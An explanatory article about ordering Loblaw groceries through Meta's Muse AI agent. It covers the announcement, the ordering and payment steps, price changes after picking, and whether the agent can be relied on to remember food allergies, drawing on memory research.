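# Buying Loblaw Groceries Through Meta's Muse AI Agent

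## What did Loblaw and Meta launch in November 2026?

Since 18 November 2026, Canadians have been able to buy groceries from Loblaw, the country's largest retailer, through Muse, an app from Facebook's parent company, Meta. Muse is an AI agent, meaning software that uses a language model (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to take actions for a person, such as placing orders, as well as to answer questions. A shopper can tell Muse what the household wants to eat, have it fill a basket from a Loblaw store, and pay without leaving the app.

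The industry calls this agentic commerce, meaning that an AI agent finds products or completes the purchase for the shopper. In its most limited form, the software suggests a product and the shopper buys it on the store's own website. In more extensive forms, the shopper goes from suggestion to payment inside the AI service, as in the example of a seasonal skincare routine in Retail Insider's *Loblaw Expands AI Commerce With Google Gemini* (2026). The Muse arrangement is one of the more extensive forms, since the shopper may only need to make a request and approve the purchase before payment.

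Loblaw announced in a press release that it was making its product catalogue accessible through Muse, and that customers could now go from choosing a store to paying at participating banners (store brands run by a retail group, such as Loblaw's supermarket chains). The French text of the release appears in Les News Eco's *Loblaw devient le premier détaillant canadien à proposer une expérience de magasinage* (2026).

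Loblaw also called itself the first Canadian retailer to offer this. The claim applies only to Muse, which had reached Canada exactly two months earlier. Loblaw had already announced a shopping app inside ChatGPT in February (Loblaw, 2026).

The release is short and rather general, with no examples of meals or shopping lists. Most of the detail about groceries comes from Meta and from press coverage. To Do Canada's *Canadians Can Now Shop Loblaw Products Through Meta’s AI Agent Muse* (2026) illustrated the service with a last-minute dinner party whose host has not decided what to cook. Muse helps with the menu, works out which groceries the host needs, and adds them to a basket for checkout. It must ask for confirmation before it makes the purchase.

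Global News' *Loblaw now allows users to buy groceries via Meta’s Muse AI* quotes Meta as saying that Muse "can remember brand preferences and information like food allergies". Meta said this would make planning the next week even easier.

Meta said that Muse can remember an allergy, which is not a promise that it will check every product in the basket against that allergy. A shopper could easily mistake one for the other. Loblaw's release mentioned neither memory nor allergies.

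Lauren Steinberg, Loblaw's chief digital officer, said in a statement quoted by To Do Canada that Canadians are finding products and deciding what to buy "in more places than ever before", and that Loblaw wants to be present in those places. In the French release, Steinberg also promised more choice, better access to products and greater convenience. Steinberg had made a similar case in February, when Loblaw announced a collaboration with Google, calling agentic commerce "a natural evolution of how our customers want to shop" (Retail IT Insights, 2026). Steinberg gave no figure in either statement for how many customers want to shop this way, and did not mention lower prices as a benefit of the Muse arrangement.

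### Loblaw

Loblaw Companies Limited is based in Brampton, Ontario, and trades on the Toronto Stock Exchange. It describes itself as Canada's food and pharmacy leader and largest retailer. An older company profile listed more than 2,400 locations, including franchises. Morningstar's *Loblaw Companies Ltd* lists a workforce of 220,000.

Loblaw published its third-quarter results the day after the Muse announcement. Sales for the quarter ended 10 October 2026 rose to $19.86 billion from $19.16 billion a year earlier (all sums are in Canadian dollars), according to BNN Bloomberg's *Loblaw reports Q3 profit and sales up from year ago* (2026). Profit attributable to common shareholders rose much faster, from $794 million to $1.19 billion, but much of the increase came from selling PC Financial, Loblaw's banking business, at a pre-tax gain of $432 million. Adjusted earnings, which give a better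 idea of how the shops are doing, rose from 68 to 74 cents a share.

Groceries brought in $14.05 billion of the quarter's sales and drugstores, mainly Shoppers Drug Mart, $5.81 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Investor Outlook* (2026). Loblaw runs its grocery stores under many banners, and many customers may not think of them as one company. Uber and Loblaw's *Uber Eats and Loblaw Partner to Bring On-Demand Grocery Delivery* (2025) lists ten grocery banners that joined the delivery app Uber Eats in November 2025: Fortinos, Loblaws, Maxi, No Frills, Provigo, Real Atlantic Superstore, Real Canadian Superstore, valu-mart, Your Independent Grocer and Zehrs. Shoppers Drug Mart and stores in Newfoundland and Labrador also joined. Some of the grocery banners, such as No Frills and Maxi, are discount chains, while others are conventional supermarkets with a wider range and usually higher prices.

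Loblaw also owns several of the brands it sells, including President's Choice, No Name and the clothing line Joe Fresh. Morningstar estimates that private labels make up about 30% of Loblaw's sales. A request that names no brand, such as "pasta sauce" or "oat milk", can therefore lead to either a Loblaw product or another company's.

Discount chains matter more to Loblaw's business than they used to. Richard Dufresne, the chief financial officer, told BNN Bloomberg that shoppers were shifting towards them, and nine of the 18 stores Loblaw opened in the quarter were discount stores. Grocery sales at existing stores grew by 0.6%, compared with 2% a year earlier, as people made fewer trips but spent more on each.

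Online sales grew much faster, by 17%. Loblaw (2025) reported similar growth of 18% for the same quarter of the previous year, so its online business was already growing quickly before Muse launched. Dufresne added that the grocer's best customers shop both online and in stores.

Loblaw's online grocery service is PC Express, through which customers order from a nearby store. Shoppers using the ChatGPT app also complete their purchases there, after exploring meals and selecting products in the chat, according to Retail Insider's *Loblaw Launches Grocery Shopping in ChatGPT*.

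Loblaw's banners share a loyalty programme, PC Optimum. Members collect points and redeem them at participating stores for groceries, beauty products, gas, clothing and other goods, according to Torys' *EQB acquires PC Financial from Loblaw* (2025). Patterson (2026) reported in *Shoppers Drug Mart Expands Online Pickup to 700 Stores* that a redesigned PC Optimum app connects the retail banners, and that about 700 Shoppers Drug Mart stores now offer pickup of online orders, up from 500 in July. Loblaw was therefore drawing customers to its own app in the same month that it opened its catalogue to Meta's.

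### Muse

Muse is an AI agent that carries out tasks for the user. It is separate from Meta AI, the chat and voice assistant that Meta already offered in Canada and that also runs on the company's Ray-Ban glasses. According to iPhone in Canada (2026), Muse has its own computer in the cloud, with a web browser, a file system and a terminal (a window for typing commands), so it can search the web, fill in forms, complete purchases and keep working after the user closes the app.

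If someone asks for a lasagne recipe for six, a chatbot writes out the recipe, perhaps with a shopping list. An agent with access to a shop can also look up the pasta sheets and tinned tomatoes, choose a size and brand of each, put them in a basket and ask whether it may pay. This saves the shopper time, but it makes mistakes more serious, because a poor choice that could be ignored as a chatbot's suggestion becomes part of a paid order unless the shopper notices it at the approval step.

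At launch, Meta presented Muse as an agent for everybody, with no technical experience required. Meta said it could book travel, sell a car, get a bill lowered or adjust a training plan. Meta also said Muse could turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list, suggest a menu for a dinner party, and remember the guests' dietary restrictions before sending out the invitations. Muse uses the Muse Spark model, which Meta called its most capable to date. Each user's Muse runs on a separate virtual computer, the Muse Secure VM, where a second program, Sentinel, controls what Muse may send to the outside world.

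Muse became available in the United States on 8 September 2026, on iPhone, Android and the web, and in Canada on 18 September. Blake (2026) reported in *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Now Available in Canada* that Meta announced the expansion that Friday afternoon in a post on X and directed Canadians to its website to download Muse. People can use Muse in its own app, on its website or through WhatsApp, where they message it much as they would a friend.

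Meta described Muse as free for most of what people need, with subscription plans for those who want to do more. Its launch post did not list prices for the plans or a minimum age. It also did not say where free use ends, so a household that orders groceries through Muse every week cannot tell from the post whether it would eventually have to pay.

Alongside the Loblaw news, Meta announced that Muse Voice was rolling out in Canada on mobile, the web and Mac. It lets people talk with Muse in real time instead of typing, according to To Do Canada. This could be handy for grocery shopping, because a person can go through the fridge and call out what is missing.

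The Loblaw connection is new because Loblaw has deliberately opened its catalogue to Muse. Muse could already open a browser, fill in forms and make purchases in September, so a Canadian could have tried asking it to order from a Loblaw website. An agent that works from a retailer's own product data should have less trouble finding items, prices and stock than one that clicks through web pages designed for people. This is an inference from how such links usually work, because Loblaw did not describe the technical side in its release.

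### What the announcement left out

To Do Canada noted on launch day that the names of the participating banners, a detailed account of the checkout, and the delivery fees were missing. Neither company appears to have supplied any of this information by early December 2026.

The list of participating banners is the most surprising omission, because Loblaw named each banner when it joined Uber Eats a year earlier. Shoppers can use Muse to buy groceries at discount prices if No Frills and Maxi take part, but if only the conventional supermarkets do, the same basket may cost more and shoppers might not notice. Availability could also vary by location, since several banners operate in only one part of the country, such as Provigo and Maxi in Quebec.

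Loblaw wrote only that customers can use Muse from store selection to payment. PC Express completes orders that begin in ChatGPT, and it would be natural for Loblaw to use the same system here, but the company did not mention PC Express in the release. Meta said in September that Muse can pay with Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, but Loblaw did not say whether its orders use Link. These details determine which company takes the payment and which one a customer should contact about a problem.

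Loblaw did not say whether Muse orders are for delivery, pickup or either, and it did not give any delivery fees. It also did not say whether Muse shows the same shelf prices as PC Express, so readers cannot tell from the announcement whether an order through Muse costs more than the same order placed directly.

Loblaw also did not say in the release how much of its "product catalogue" Muse can reach. The company sells cosmetics, clothes and medicines as well as food, and its February arrangement with Google covered health, beauty and apparel products. Loblaw did not mention the PC Optimum programme either, so regular customers have no assurance that a Muse order will earn points or that Muse can apply their member offers.

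A shopper can probably settle some of these questions by starting an order. The first step is choosing a store, which should show which nearby banners take part. Muse has to ask before it buys anything, so someone who wants to know the fees could build a basket, look at the total and decline.

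## How does Muse turn a request into a paid grocery order?

Suppose a shopper in Ontario writes to Muse on a Thursday: "Dinner for six on Saturday. One guest is allergic to sesame. Keep it under $90." To fill this order, Muse needs a menu, a list of ingredients, a store, a basket of actual packages and a way to pay. Meta's general description of how Muse works and Stripe's documentation of a payment method that Muse can use are enough to reconstruct most of the steps, though neither Loblaw nor Meta has published a walk-through of such an order. The dinner, its prices and its fees are invented.

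### The parts of Muse that do the work

Muse Spark, the language model, reads the request and plans what to do. It only produces text, so it relies on a program called a harness to open web pages and fill a basket. The harness sends it the conversation so far and a list of the tools it may use. Muse Spark returns either a message for the shopper or a tool call, such as a search for pitas. The harness runs any tool call, adds the results to the conversation and sends it all back. This repeats, perhaps dozens of times for a dinner, until the job is finished or the shopper has to answer a question.

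The harness runs on the Muse Secure VM. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes the VM as a Linux machine with enough storage and processing power for real work. The model seems to run elsewhere, since Muse sends limited data out of the machine for inference (running the model on an input).

Meta keeps the harness, the user's working files and the tools inside an enclosed area of the machine called the runtime cell. A program with full administrator rights inside the cell has only an ordinary user's rights outside it. The security services run outside the cell because the cell handles unvetted material such as web pages. One of these services uses separate models to check Muse Spark's inputs and outputs for problems such as prompt injection, which is text hidden in a page or listing that an agent mistakes for an instruction.

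Passwords and payment details go into a credential store, also outside the cell. Meta's *Introducing Muse* says Muse can use them without seeing them, including passwords the user types into Muse's browser. Such systems usually give the agent a placeholder, which a service the agent can't access replaces with the real password when the request is sent. Sheasha's statement that the harness "doesn't see real credentials" fits that design. If Muse needs to sign in to a Loblaw account, the password should therefore never appear in the text that Muse Spark reads.

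Everything Muse sends to the outside world passes through Sentinel, which Muse can't override. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, Sentinel can allow an action, block it or send it to the user for approval. Users can also limit a permission to a certain task, service, transaction or period of time. A search for feta and a payment of $86 both go through Sentinel, but only the payment should produce an approval request, which Muse must send to the user before a sensitive step.

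Connectors link Muse to outside services. For each connector in the first set, Meta worked with the service's provider to integrate its programming interface (commands that let one program request data or actions from another) and wrote detailed instructions for Muse on using it. Muse can also write its own connector for a service that has a suitable interface, and it can use the browser for services that don't.

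### From the request to a shopping list

Muse creates a meal plan from the message about Saturday's dinner and anything relevant in its memory, such as a guest's dislike of fish. For example, it might propose chicken souvlaki with rice, Greek salad, pitas and tzatziki, followed by strawberries and ice cream.

The request leaves open whether the $90 has to cover drinks or the delivery fee, whether any of the six are small children, and whether the shopper already has olive oil and oregano. Muse can ask or guess. A wrong guess is easy to correct, because the shopper can still reply "no lamb, no chicken, think again" before Muse puts anything in a basket.

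Muse then turns the menu into quantities for six, such as 1.2 kg of chicken thighs, 12 pitas and 400 g of tzatziki. This is ordinary recipe arithmetic, but a mistake, such as leaving out the rice when scaling up a recipe for four, will make the basket wrong even if every later step works.

The list also has to state the allergy as a condition on particular products. "Pitas, no sesame in the ingredients" is better than "pitas", since some pitas have sesame seeds on top and others contain sesame flour. Muse can only apply the condition if it has the ingredients to check.

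### Choosing a store

A specific store has to be chosen early, because prices and stock vary by store. The choice, such as a No Frills two kilometres away, is based on the shopper's location and perhaps a preferred banner.

Loblaw hasn't explained how Muse finds that store, but the process may be similar to the one in Loblaw's ChatGPT app. Shoppers can share a postal code with that app, which then finds nearby banners and matches the ingredient list to products at one of them, according to The Canadian Press' *loblaw and openai partner to integrate pc express into chatgpt* (2026).

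Muse might pick the nearest store when a discount store slightly further away would have left more room under the $90 limit, or it might use an old address from memory. The basket would look normal in either case, so the shopper should check the store's name before looking at any of the products.

### Reading a catalogue or operating a website

An agent can find the pitas either by querying the retailer's catalogue through a programming interface or by opening the retailer's website in a browser and using the search box, as a person would.

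When the agent searches a catalogue for pitas at a given store, it gets back a list of records with separate fields for details such as name, size and price. On a website, it has to interpret the page, including banners, pop-ups and sponsored products, and it may mistake the price per 100 g for the pack price, or a members' price for the regular one.

The website's one advantage on prices and stock is that it shows what a human customer would see at that moment, provided the agent has selected the right store. A catalogue feed is only as current as its last update, so a feed that the retailer refreshes overnight could still list strawberries that sold out at noon. Neither method can guarantee that the strawberries will be on the shelf when an employee picks the order on Saturday.

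The two methods also fail differently. A browser agent can click the wrong button, add an item twice or get stuck when the site changes its layout. Link warns users of its agent wallet that some sites block automated purchases with CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to tell people from software) or other bot detection. A catalogue agent avoids most of these problems, but it depends on what the retailer has put in the records. If the records have no ingredients field, the agent can't check them for sesame, though the website might show a photograph of the label.

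A catalogue also lets the retailer decide which products the agent can see. *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* (Manic, 2026) points out that Walmart decides which products Muse can choose from, and that neither shoppers nor sellers can see how Walmart ranks them. Loblaw could do the same, and would have a reason to because it owns so many brands, but nothing published shows how it ranks products for Muse.

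#### Which method does Loblaw use?

Loblaw hasn't said how Muse turns a request into a paid order. Its release in Les News Eco describes opening a product catalogue to Muse, which sounds much more like providing a programming interface than having Muse use a browser. The word "connect" in the headline of MobileSyrup's *Loblaw is the first Canadian retailer to connect to Muse* (2026) also suggests this. Business Quarter's *Meta brings agentic commerce to Britain* (2026) names Sainsbury's and Ocado among fourteen retail and travel partners for Muse's British launch, so Meta probably has a standard way of adding retailers.

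Muse therefore most likely reads Loblaw's catalogue through a connector. It might still pay on a Loblaw web page in its browser, and the shopper might not notice the switch.

Loblaw also hasn't said whether the connection follows a published commerce protocol, a shared set of rules for how agents and stores exchange products, baskets and payments. At least two protocols are candidates. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol lets agents deal directly with retailers' systems, and the companies involved include Walmart, Shopify, Etsy and Target, according to RetailWire's *Walmart Plans to Overhaul 650 Stores*. The other is the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe, which Meta already uses for a "Buy now" button in Facebook ads, according to Stripe's announcement. Meta can therefore work with that protocol, but the Facebook checkout is a separate product, and Loblaw has no stated part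 in it.

Whether Loblaw uses a published protocol matters to shoppers mainly because the protocol would determine what information an order can include. If Loblaw used one, anyone could check whether it allows loyalty numbers or substitution instructions, while only Loblaw and Meta would know what a private connection allows.

### Matching products and filling the basket

In this step, Muse turns the shopping list into a basket of specific packages from the store's products. The table shows what Muse might choose for the souvlaki dinner, assuming the kitchen already has oil and oregano.

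| Ingredient | Needed | What the store sells | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken thighs | 1.2 kg | By weight, $15.00 per kg | $18.00 |
| Pitas | 12 | Two packs of 6 | $7.00 |
| Tzatziki | 400 g | Two 250 g tubs | $9.00 |
| Rice | 500 g | One 2 kg bag | $6.00 |
| Tomatoes | 1 kg | By weight, $5.00 per kg | $5.00 |
| Cucumbers | 2 | Singly | $4.00 |
| Feta | 200 g | One 200 g pack | $6.50 |
| Lemons | 3 | Singly | $3.00 |
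| Strawberries | 900 g | Two 454 g boxes | $9.00 |
| Ice cream | 1 L | One 1.5 L tub | $7.00 |
| Sparkling lemonade | 2 bottles | Singly | $6.00 |
| **Basket** | | | **$80.50** |

Package sizes raise the cost of the order. The dinner uses $1.50 worth of rice, but the shopper has to buy the whole $6.00 bag. It also uses only $7.20 worth of a $9.00 package of tzatziki. An agent that priced the menu by recipe amounts would underestimate the cost of these two items alone by $6.30, and might tell the shopper that the dinner fits the budget when it doesn't.

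Many of the mistakes Muse could make are mundane. It could choose one pack of pitas instead of two, a family tray of chicken instead of 1.2 kg, or sweetened yogurt because its name includes "Greek". It could also make a reasonable choice that the shopper doesn't want, such as a more expensive brand of feta when No Name would have been fine. Biases in how agents choose among similar products can add to these problems.

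Muse should check the ingredients of the pitas and the tzatziki for sesame, because a product's name may not mention it. If the catalogue doesn't list the ingredients, Muse should tell the shopper and let them decide.

### The approval request

Muse now has a basket and needs the shopper's permission to buy it. The shopper reviews the basket, the store and the total, then approves or declines the order.

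If the order goes through Link, Stripe's wallet, the user must also approve a "spend request", which authorizes a maximum amount for the purchase. The user confirms it with a passkey, a fingerprint or a face scan, and Link doesn't accept a password. When Stripe announced the arrangement with Muse, it said that consumers approve the total in the chat. The shopper may therefore see one combined confirmation or two in a row, and neither company has shown what this looks like for a Loblaw order.

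The approval screen may not list every item, which matters for the guest with the allergy. Stripe's developer guide, *Enable agents to spend*, requires the agent to supply an amount and a description of at least 100 characters, but a list of items is optional. An agent could therefore meet the requirements with a total and a sentence about groceries for a dinner for six, without mentioning the pitas. Meta may well include the full list, but the shopper should open the basket and read it before approving the purchase.

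Link's help page says in one place that the shopper has 30 minutes to respond to the request, and in another that they have 10. Stripe's guide says 30, but adds that an agent on the default settings stops waiting after 10 minutes, which might explain the shorter figure. It's safer to respond within 10 minutes. If the request expires, Link charges nothing, and the shopper can ask Muse to send another.

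Meta has tried to limit the number of approval requests. Its executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action can start approving them reflexively. By that reasoning, one careful confirmation at the end of a grocery order is better than eleven separate ones for the items. But the shopper then sees all of Muse's choices at once, when they are most impatient to finish.

### Paying with a one-time-use card

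After approval, Link gives Muse a way to pay that works only for this purchase. At the more than one million businesses that accept Link, Muse can check out with the payment method the shopper has saved in Link. For other businesses, Link issues a single-use virtual card with its own number, expiry date and security code, which Muse enters in the store's card form. The shopper's real card number stays with Link.

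Link can limit the card by amount, currency and merchant, according to Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay*. A thief who obtained the number of a card limited to $90 at one grocer couldn't do much with it. But these limits don't help if Muse buys the wrong thing at the right store for the right price. Link tells users that they are responsible for all purchases their agent makes, even when the agent accidentally buys a different product from the one it first showed them. (It also offers purchase protections on eligible orders.)

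Payment can fail after the shopper has approved it. Link may not accept the saved card for agent purchases, the bank may ask for another identity check, or the store's checkout may reject the virtual card. Link warns that an approved spend request doesn't prove that the store received a payment or created an order. It advises users to check both their Link activity and the store's order history before approving a second request for the same purchase, which could create a duplicate order.

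Currency is a smaller risk. Stripe's developer tools use US dollars unless the agent sets another currency, so a Canadian shopper using a careless integration could be asked to approve $90 in US dollars instead of Canadian. Meta has presumably dealt with this, but the shopper can easily check the currency on the approval screen.

#### Does this apply to Loblaw orders?

Canadians can probably use Link with Muse, but nobody has confirmed that Loblaw orders go through it. Stripe's announcement about Muse mentioned only US consumers, but it came before Muse reached Canada. Link's help page lists Canada among the countries where people can open an account for agent purchases, and Stripe's guide says agent payments are available to Canadian customers.

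Payment might instead go through PayPal. PYMNTS's *Meta Adds PayPal to Muse AI Assistant for Global Checkout* (2026) reported in September that Muse users could pay this way at merchants worldwide that accept PayPal. Meta has also said that Shop Pay, a wallet from the Canadian company Shopify, is coming to Muse. Another possibility is that Loblaw takes the payment itself through PC Express, as it does for orders that start in ChatGPT. The shopper might then use a card already stored in a Loblaw account rather than the one-time-use card.

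### Why the final charge can differ from the basket

The souvlaki basket comes to $80.50 before tax and pickup. Ontario charges 13% sales tax on soft drinks but none on most basic groceries, so the lemonade adds 78 cents in tax. If pickup costs $5.00 including tax, the total at the approval step is $86.28, which is under $90.

An employee now picks the order. Trays of chicken thighs rarely weigh exactly 1.2 kg, and the closest one weighs 1.35 kg. The tomatoes come to 1.1 kg. The store has run out of the chosen tzatziki, so it substitutes a different brand at $6.00 a tub instead of $4.50.

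| Change | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Basket | $80.50 | $80.50 |
| Tax on the lemonade | $0.78 | $81.28 |
| Pickup fee | $5.00 | $86.28 |
| Extra 150 g of chicken | $2.25 | $88.53 |
| Extra 100 g of tomatoes | $0.50 | $89.03 |
| Dearer tzatziki, two tubs | $3.00 | $92.03 |

The weights alone raise the total from the $86.28 shown at the approval step to $89.03, which is still within the shopper's budget. The tzatziki then takes it over budget. Choosing delivery for $9.00 instead of pickup for $5.00 would have brought the order to $90.28 before the chicken was weighed.

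Whether the card covers the final charge depends on how much the shopper authorized. If Muse sent a spend request for exactly $86.28, the card shouldn't cover a charge of $89.03. According to Stripe's guide, when a charge exceeds the approved amount, the agent has to create a new request for the correct sum. An agent can also ask to raise an approved amount, but only before it has used the card, and the customer has to approve again. The guide addresses shipping or tax that appears late in checkout, but a grocery total can change two days after checkout.

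Muse could avoid some of this by requesting $90 as a maximum, since the final charge can be lower than the spend request, according to Link. That would cover the heavier chicken and tomatoes but not the tzatziki. Some online grocers also place a temporary hold on the card for more than the basket total, to allow for weighed items. A hold 10% above $86.28 would be $94.91, and a card limited to $90 would decline it even if the final bill were lower.

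The best way to respect a firm limit is to leave a margin. Muse could treat $90 as the shopper's maximum final total, aim for a basket of about $75, and drop the lemonade if necessary. Whether it does this is unknown, but a shopper can ask for it by writing "under $90 including fees and tax, with some room for weighed items".

The free version of Muse should be enough for an occasional dinner. Axios reported that subscriptions for heavier use were US$20 and US$100 a month at the American launch.

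### Loyalty points and store offers

Muse orders could technically earn PC Optimum points and include members' offers, though Loblaw hasn't promised either. At least one published protocol, the Universal Commerce Protocol, lets retailers bring loyalty prompts and offers into conversations with an AI agent, according to RetailWire. If checkout takes place in PC Express, Loblaw can also recognize a member's account there.

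If the shopper doesn't sign in to a Loblaw account, Loblaw may have no way to tell who should get the points for the order. Even with a sign-in, Muse might receive the ordinary shelf prices while it builds the basket, with member prices appearing only at checkout, if at all. It could then choose one brand of ice cream because it is 50 cents cheaper, even though the shopper has an offer worth $2 in points on the other. Before switching, regular members can compare one Muse basket with the same basket in PC Express.

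### Pickup or delivery

The last step requires the paid order, a time, and, for delivery, an address. MobileSyrup says Muse can help with "food delivery", though Loblaw hasn't confirmed this. If a shopper can choose between delivery and pickup, Muse has to settle that choice before payment because it changes the fee. Muse also has to check that the store has a free slot in time for Saturday's dinner.

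The payment may not be complete at this point. Link says some merchants authorize a purchase first and collect the final amount later, and it gives them up to seven days to do so. That is enough time for an order placed on Thursday for Saturday. An order placed ten days before a holiday dinner could exceed the limit if the store authorized the card immediately and waited until the day of the dinner to collect the money.

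From here on, store employees fill the order, and Muse can't control which items they pick. Meta promises users a complete audit trail of what Muse has done and plans to do, but a change made by a store employee isn't one of Muse's actions, so Loblaw would have to report it. Loblaw hasn't said whether such notices go to Muse, the shopper's email or the PC Express app. If the store replaces the pitas with a brand that contains sesame and nobody sees the notice before dinner, the last chance to catch the change is to read the packet.

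## Can Muse be relied on to remember a food allergy?

Muse can probably recall an allergy that a shopper has clearly stated, but it shouldn't be the only protection. To keep sesame out of a dinner, for example, Muse also has to connect the allergy to the right guest, find the complete ingredients for every product, and reject products that contain sesame. The store then has to send what Muse chose. There appear to be no published tests of how Muse handles food allergies. In tests, other models were usually much better at recalling a fact about someone than at acting on it.

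### How an agent's memory works

A conversation with a shopper doesn't change the language model, so an agent's memory consists of notes that other software saves and adds to the model's input later.

Suppose the guest with the allergy is a friend, Maya. First, the software (often the model itself) has to identify the allergy as worth saving, unlike the $90 limit, which matters only on Saturday. It then stores a note, such as "Maya is allergic to sesame". When the shopper plans another dinner in February, the software has to retrieve the note and add it to the model's input. Finally, the model has to use the note to exclude pitas made with sesame flour.

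Any of these steps can go wrong. The software might store "Maya avoids sesame", which sounds like a preference. A search for notes relevant to "snacks for the game" might not find anything about Maya. The model might read a clear note and still choose the wrong pitas.

According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the first version of ChatGPT's memory, from 2024, wrote notes only during a conversation and depended on strong cues, such as a request to remember something. The notes also went out of date. In 2025 OpenAI added a background process that goes through past chats and updates the notes, so it can pick up facts that the user never asked it to keep. Users can read and correct a summary of the updated notes.

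Meta wrote at launch that Muse can act on details a person mentioned only once, which suggests that it also remembers facts without being asked. Meta didn't explain how Muse decides what to keep, or whether it treats an allergy differently from a food preference.

Some memory systems let old facts fade. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes one such system, MemoryBank, which reinforces important and frequently used memories while neglected ones weaken. If Maya comes to dinner only twice a year, such a system would rarely use the memory of her allergy, so the memory would weaken unless the system treated it as important. Nothing published indicates whether Muse works this way.

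Users can also tell Muse to "forget" specific things it has learned, such as an egg allergy that a child has outgrown. But a shopper who writes "forget everything about Saturday's dinner" probably wants to delete the menu and keep any allergy mentioned with it, and Muse would have to infer that.

A Meta help page explains how users of Meta AI, the company's separate chat assistant, can view remembered details in the settings and delete them one by one. Meta's launch post for Muse doesn't mention a similar list. A shopper can still ask Muse which food allergies it has on record and whose they are, ideally before the first order and again after using the "forget" command.

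### Whose allergy is it?

A Muse account has one user, but that person may shop for a family, a grandmother and several friends. Muse needs information about who will eat the food to determine which allergies apply.

If Muse applies Maya's allergy to every order, the household never gets tahini again, which is annoying but safe. Overlooking the allergy when Maya will be eating is dangerous. For example, the shopper might write "same crowd as last time", and Muse would have to remember that Maya was there.

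Facts about people also change. A doctor might clear a child of an egg allergy in March and diagnose a cashew allergy in June. *DyadMem* (2026), a test of long-term memory, is built around such problems. A question may require working out who "she" is, or choosing the current value of something that has changed several times, with the old value left in another conversation as a distractor.

A shopper can make this easier by giving Muse explicit instructions, such as "Maya has a medical allergy to sesame. Check every product when she's coming, and ask me if you aren't sure who's coming."

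### What Canadian labels tell a shopper

Roughly 6% to 9% of Canadians have a food allergy, according to peer-reviewed household surveys. The lower figure counts only people with a convincing history or a doctor's diagnosis, while the higher one counts everyone who reports an allergy. That is around 2.5 to 3.7 million people in a country of about 41 million.

Health Canada, the federal health department, keeps a list of priority allergens, the foods that cause most of the serious reactions:

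- peanuts
- tree nuts, such as almonds and cashews
- sesame
- milk
- eggs
- fish
- crustaceans and molluscs
- soy
- wheat and triticale
- mustard

Federal rules require manufacturers to declare these allergens on most packaged food, along with other sources of gluten and added sulphites above a small amount. Labels must use plain names, so a company that uses tahini in a sauce has to write "sesame".

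The manufacturer can put that name either in the ingredient list or in a separate statement that begins with "Contains". If a catalogue has a field for the "Contains" statement but none for the ingredients, the field could be empty for pitas made with sesame flour, because the manufacturer declared the sesame in the ingredient list. An agent that treats an empty field as "no allergens" would buy them.

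"May contain sesame" warns that sesame may have got into the food by accident, for instance from a shared production line. Canadian law doesn't require this warning, so a product without one may still carry a risk that Muse couldn't detect, however carefully it read. Even when a product has the warning, Muse can't find it if the catalogue includes the ingredients but leaves out the warning below them.

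Labelling rules give less help to people with less common allergies. A manufacturer can generally list "spices" or "natural flavour" without naming each component, unless one is a priority allergen, so someone allergic to celery may have to phone the manufacturer to find out whether a product contains it. Stores also generally don't have to list the ingredients of food they pack on their own premises, such as bread from the in-store bakery.

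### From the label to the delivered bag

Muse can only check the information that Loblaw's catalogue or website provides. Loblaw did not promise in its Muse release that the catalogue includes ingredient data, or that any such data is accurate.

Food databases are generally not well suited to this job. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (Izzard, Eshkiki and Caraffini, 2026) describes current ingredient databases as incomplete, inconsistent and built for people to look things up rather than for automated reasoning. The paper is about nutrition research and does not examine Loblaw's catalogue, but a grocer with tens of thousands of products from hundreds of suppliers faces the same difficulties.

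Even a complete record can go out of date. A manufacturer may change a recipe, and the new packages may reach the store before anyone updates the catalogue. For a few weeks, the shelf may hold both versions under the same barcode. Different sizes of a product can also come from different factories and carry different warnings, so information copied from one size might be wrong for another.

Even if Muse chooses safe products, a substitution could introduce the allergen. An employee who finds the pitas out of stock will probably look for others of a similar size and price. The note about Maya is on Muse's virtual computer in Meta's cloud, and neither company has said that allergy information is passed to the employee picking the order. Muse could reduce this risk by refusing substitutions for the pitas and tzatziki, if the checkout offers that choice. The order might then arrive without them,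 but that is safer than a substitute that causes an allergic reaction.

### Experiments on memory

The following experiments tested models and agents other than Muse. Several used small, cheap or older models, so the newest models would probably do better. The experiments are still useful because they measure the steps separately.

The study closest to this question is *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, from Duke University. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 conversations of 30 rounds each. In each conversation, the user made requests about reminders, weather and shopping lists, and mentioned two important facts in passing, such as a drug allergy, a food to avoid or an emergency contact. At the end, the user asked a question that depended on one of those facts.

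With the whole conversation available, the model (Qwen2.5-7B, small enough to run on a personal device) recalled the facts 97% of the time. The researchers then used software to compress the model's working memory to a fifth of its size before asking the question. Recall fell to between 0% and 1% with every method they tried, because the methods kept recent text and text the model had attended to, and so dropped a passing remark about an allergy. With the best method, recall was 43% when the software kept two fifths of the memory and 96.5% when it kept four fifths, which saves little memory.

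Muse runs in Meta's data centres, so it doesn't have to fit into a phone. It may also keep notes outside the conversation, as Zhu and colleagues recommend. But when they tried a simple version, asking the model to write down lasting facts about the user, it recovered only 51% of them because it hadn't identified the others as worth noting. This gives shoppers a good reason to tell Muse "remember this allergy" instead of hoping that it picks it up.

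The failures were fairly harmless, since the model asked the user for the missing fact in 196 of 198 cases and never invented a different one. But someone planning a grocery order might not get that question, because an agent without the allergy information has no particular reason to ask about allergies.

Cruz (2025), in *Adaptive Focus Memory for Language Models*, tested whether GPT-4o-mini would remember a user's severe peanut allergy. The user, who was planning a trip to Thailand, mentioned the allergy early, talked about other things, and then asked what to eat. To pass, the model had to recall the allergy and take it seriously in its recommendations. Three simple ways of handling the chat history failed all 30 runs each, though one of them never gave the model the earlier messages. Cruz's own method, which marks medical facts as critical and keeps them word for word, passed 25 of 30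 runs, so it still failed five times in a short scripted conversation with one allergy.

#### Knowing a fact and acting on it

*P-ContextBench* (Brown, Bari and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between recall and action more directly. Its 100 fictional people had messages and calendar entries that revealed facts about them indirectly, for example by mentioning a pharmacy pickup instead of naming a disease. Five models received all of a person's records along with the questions, so they didn't have to search for anything.

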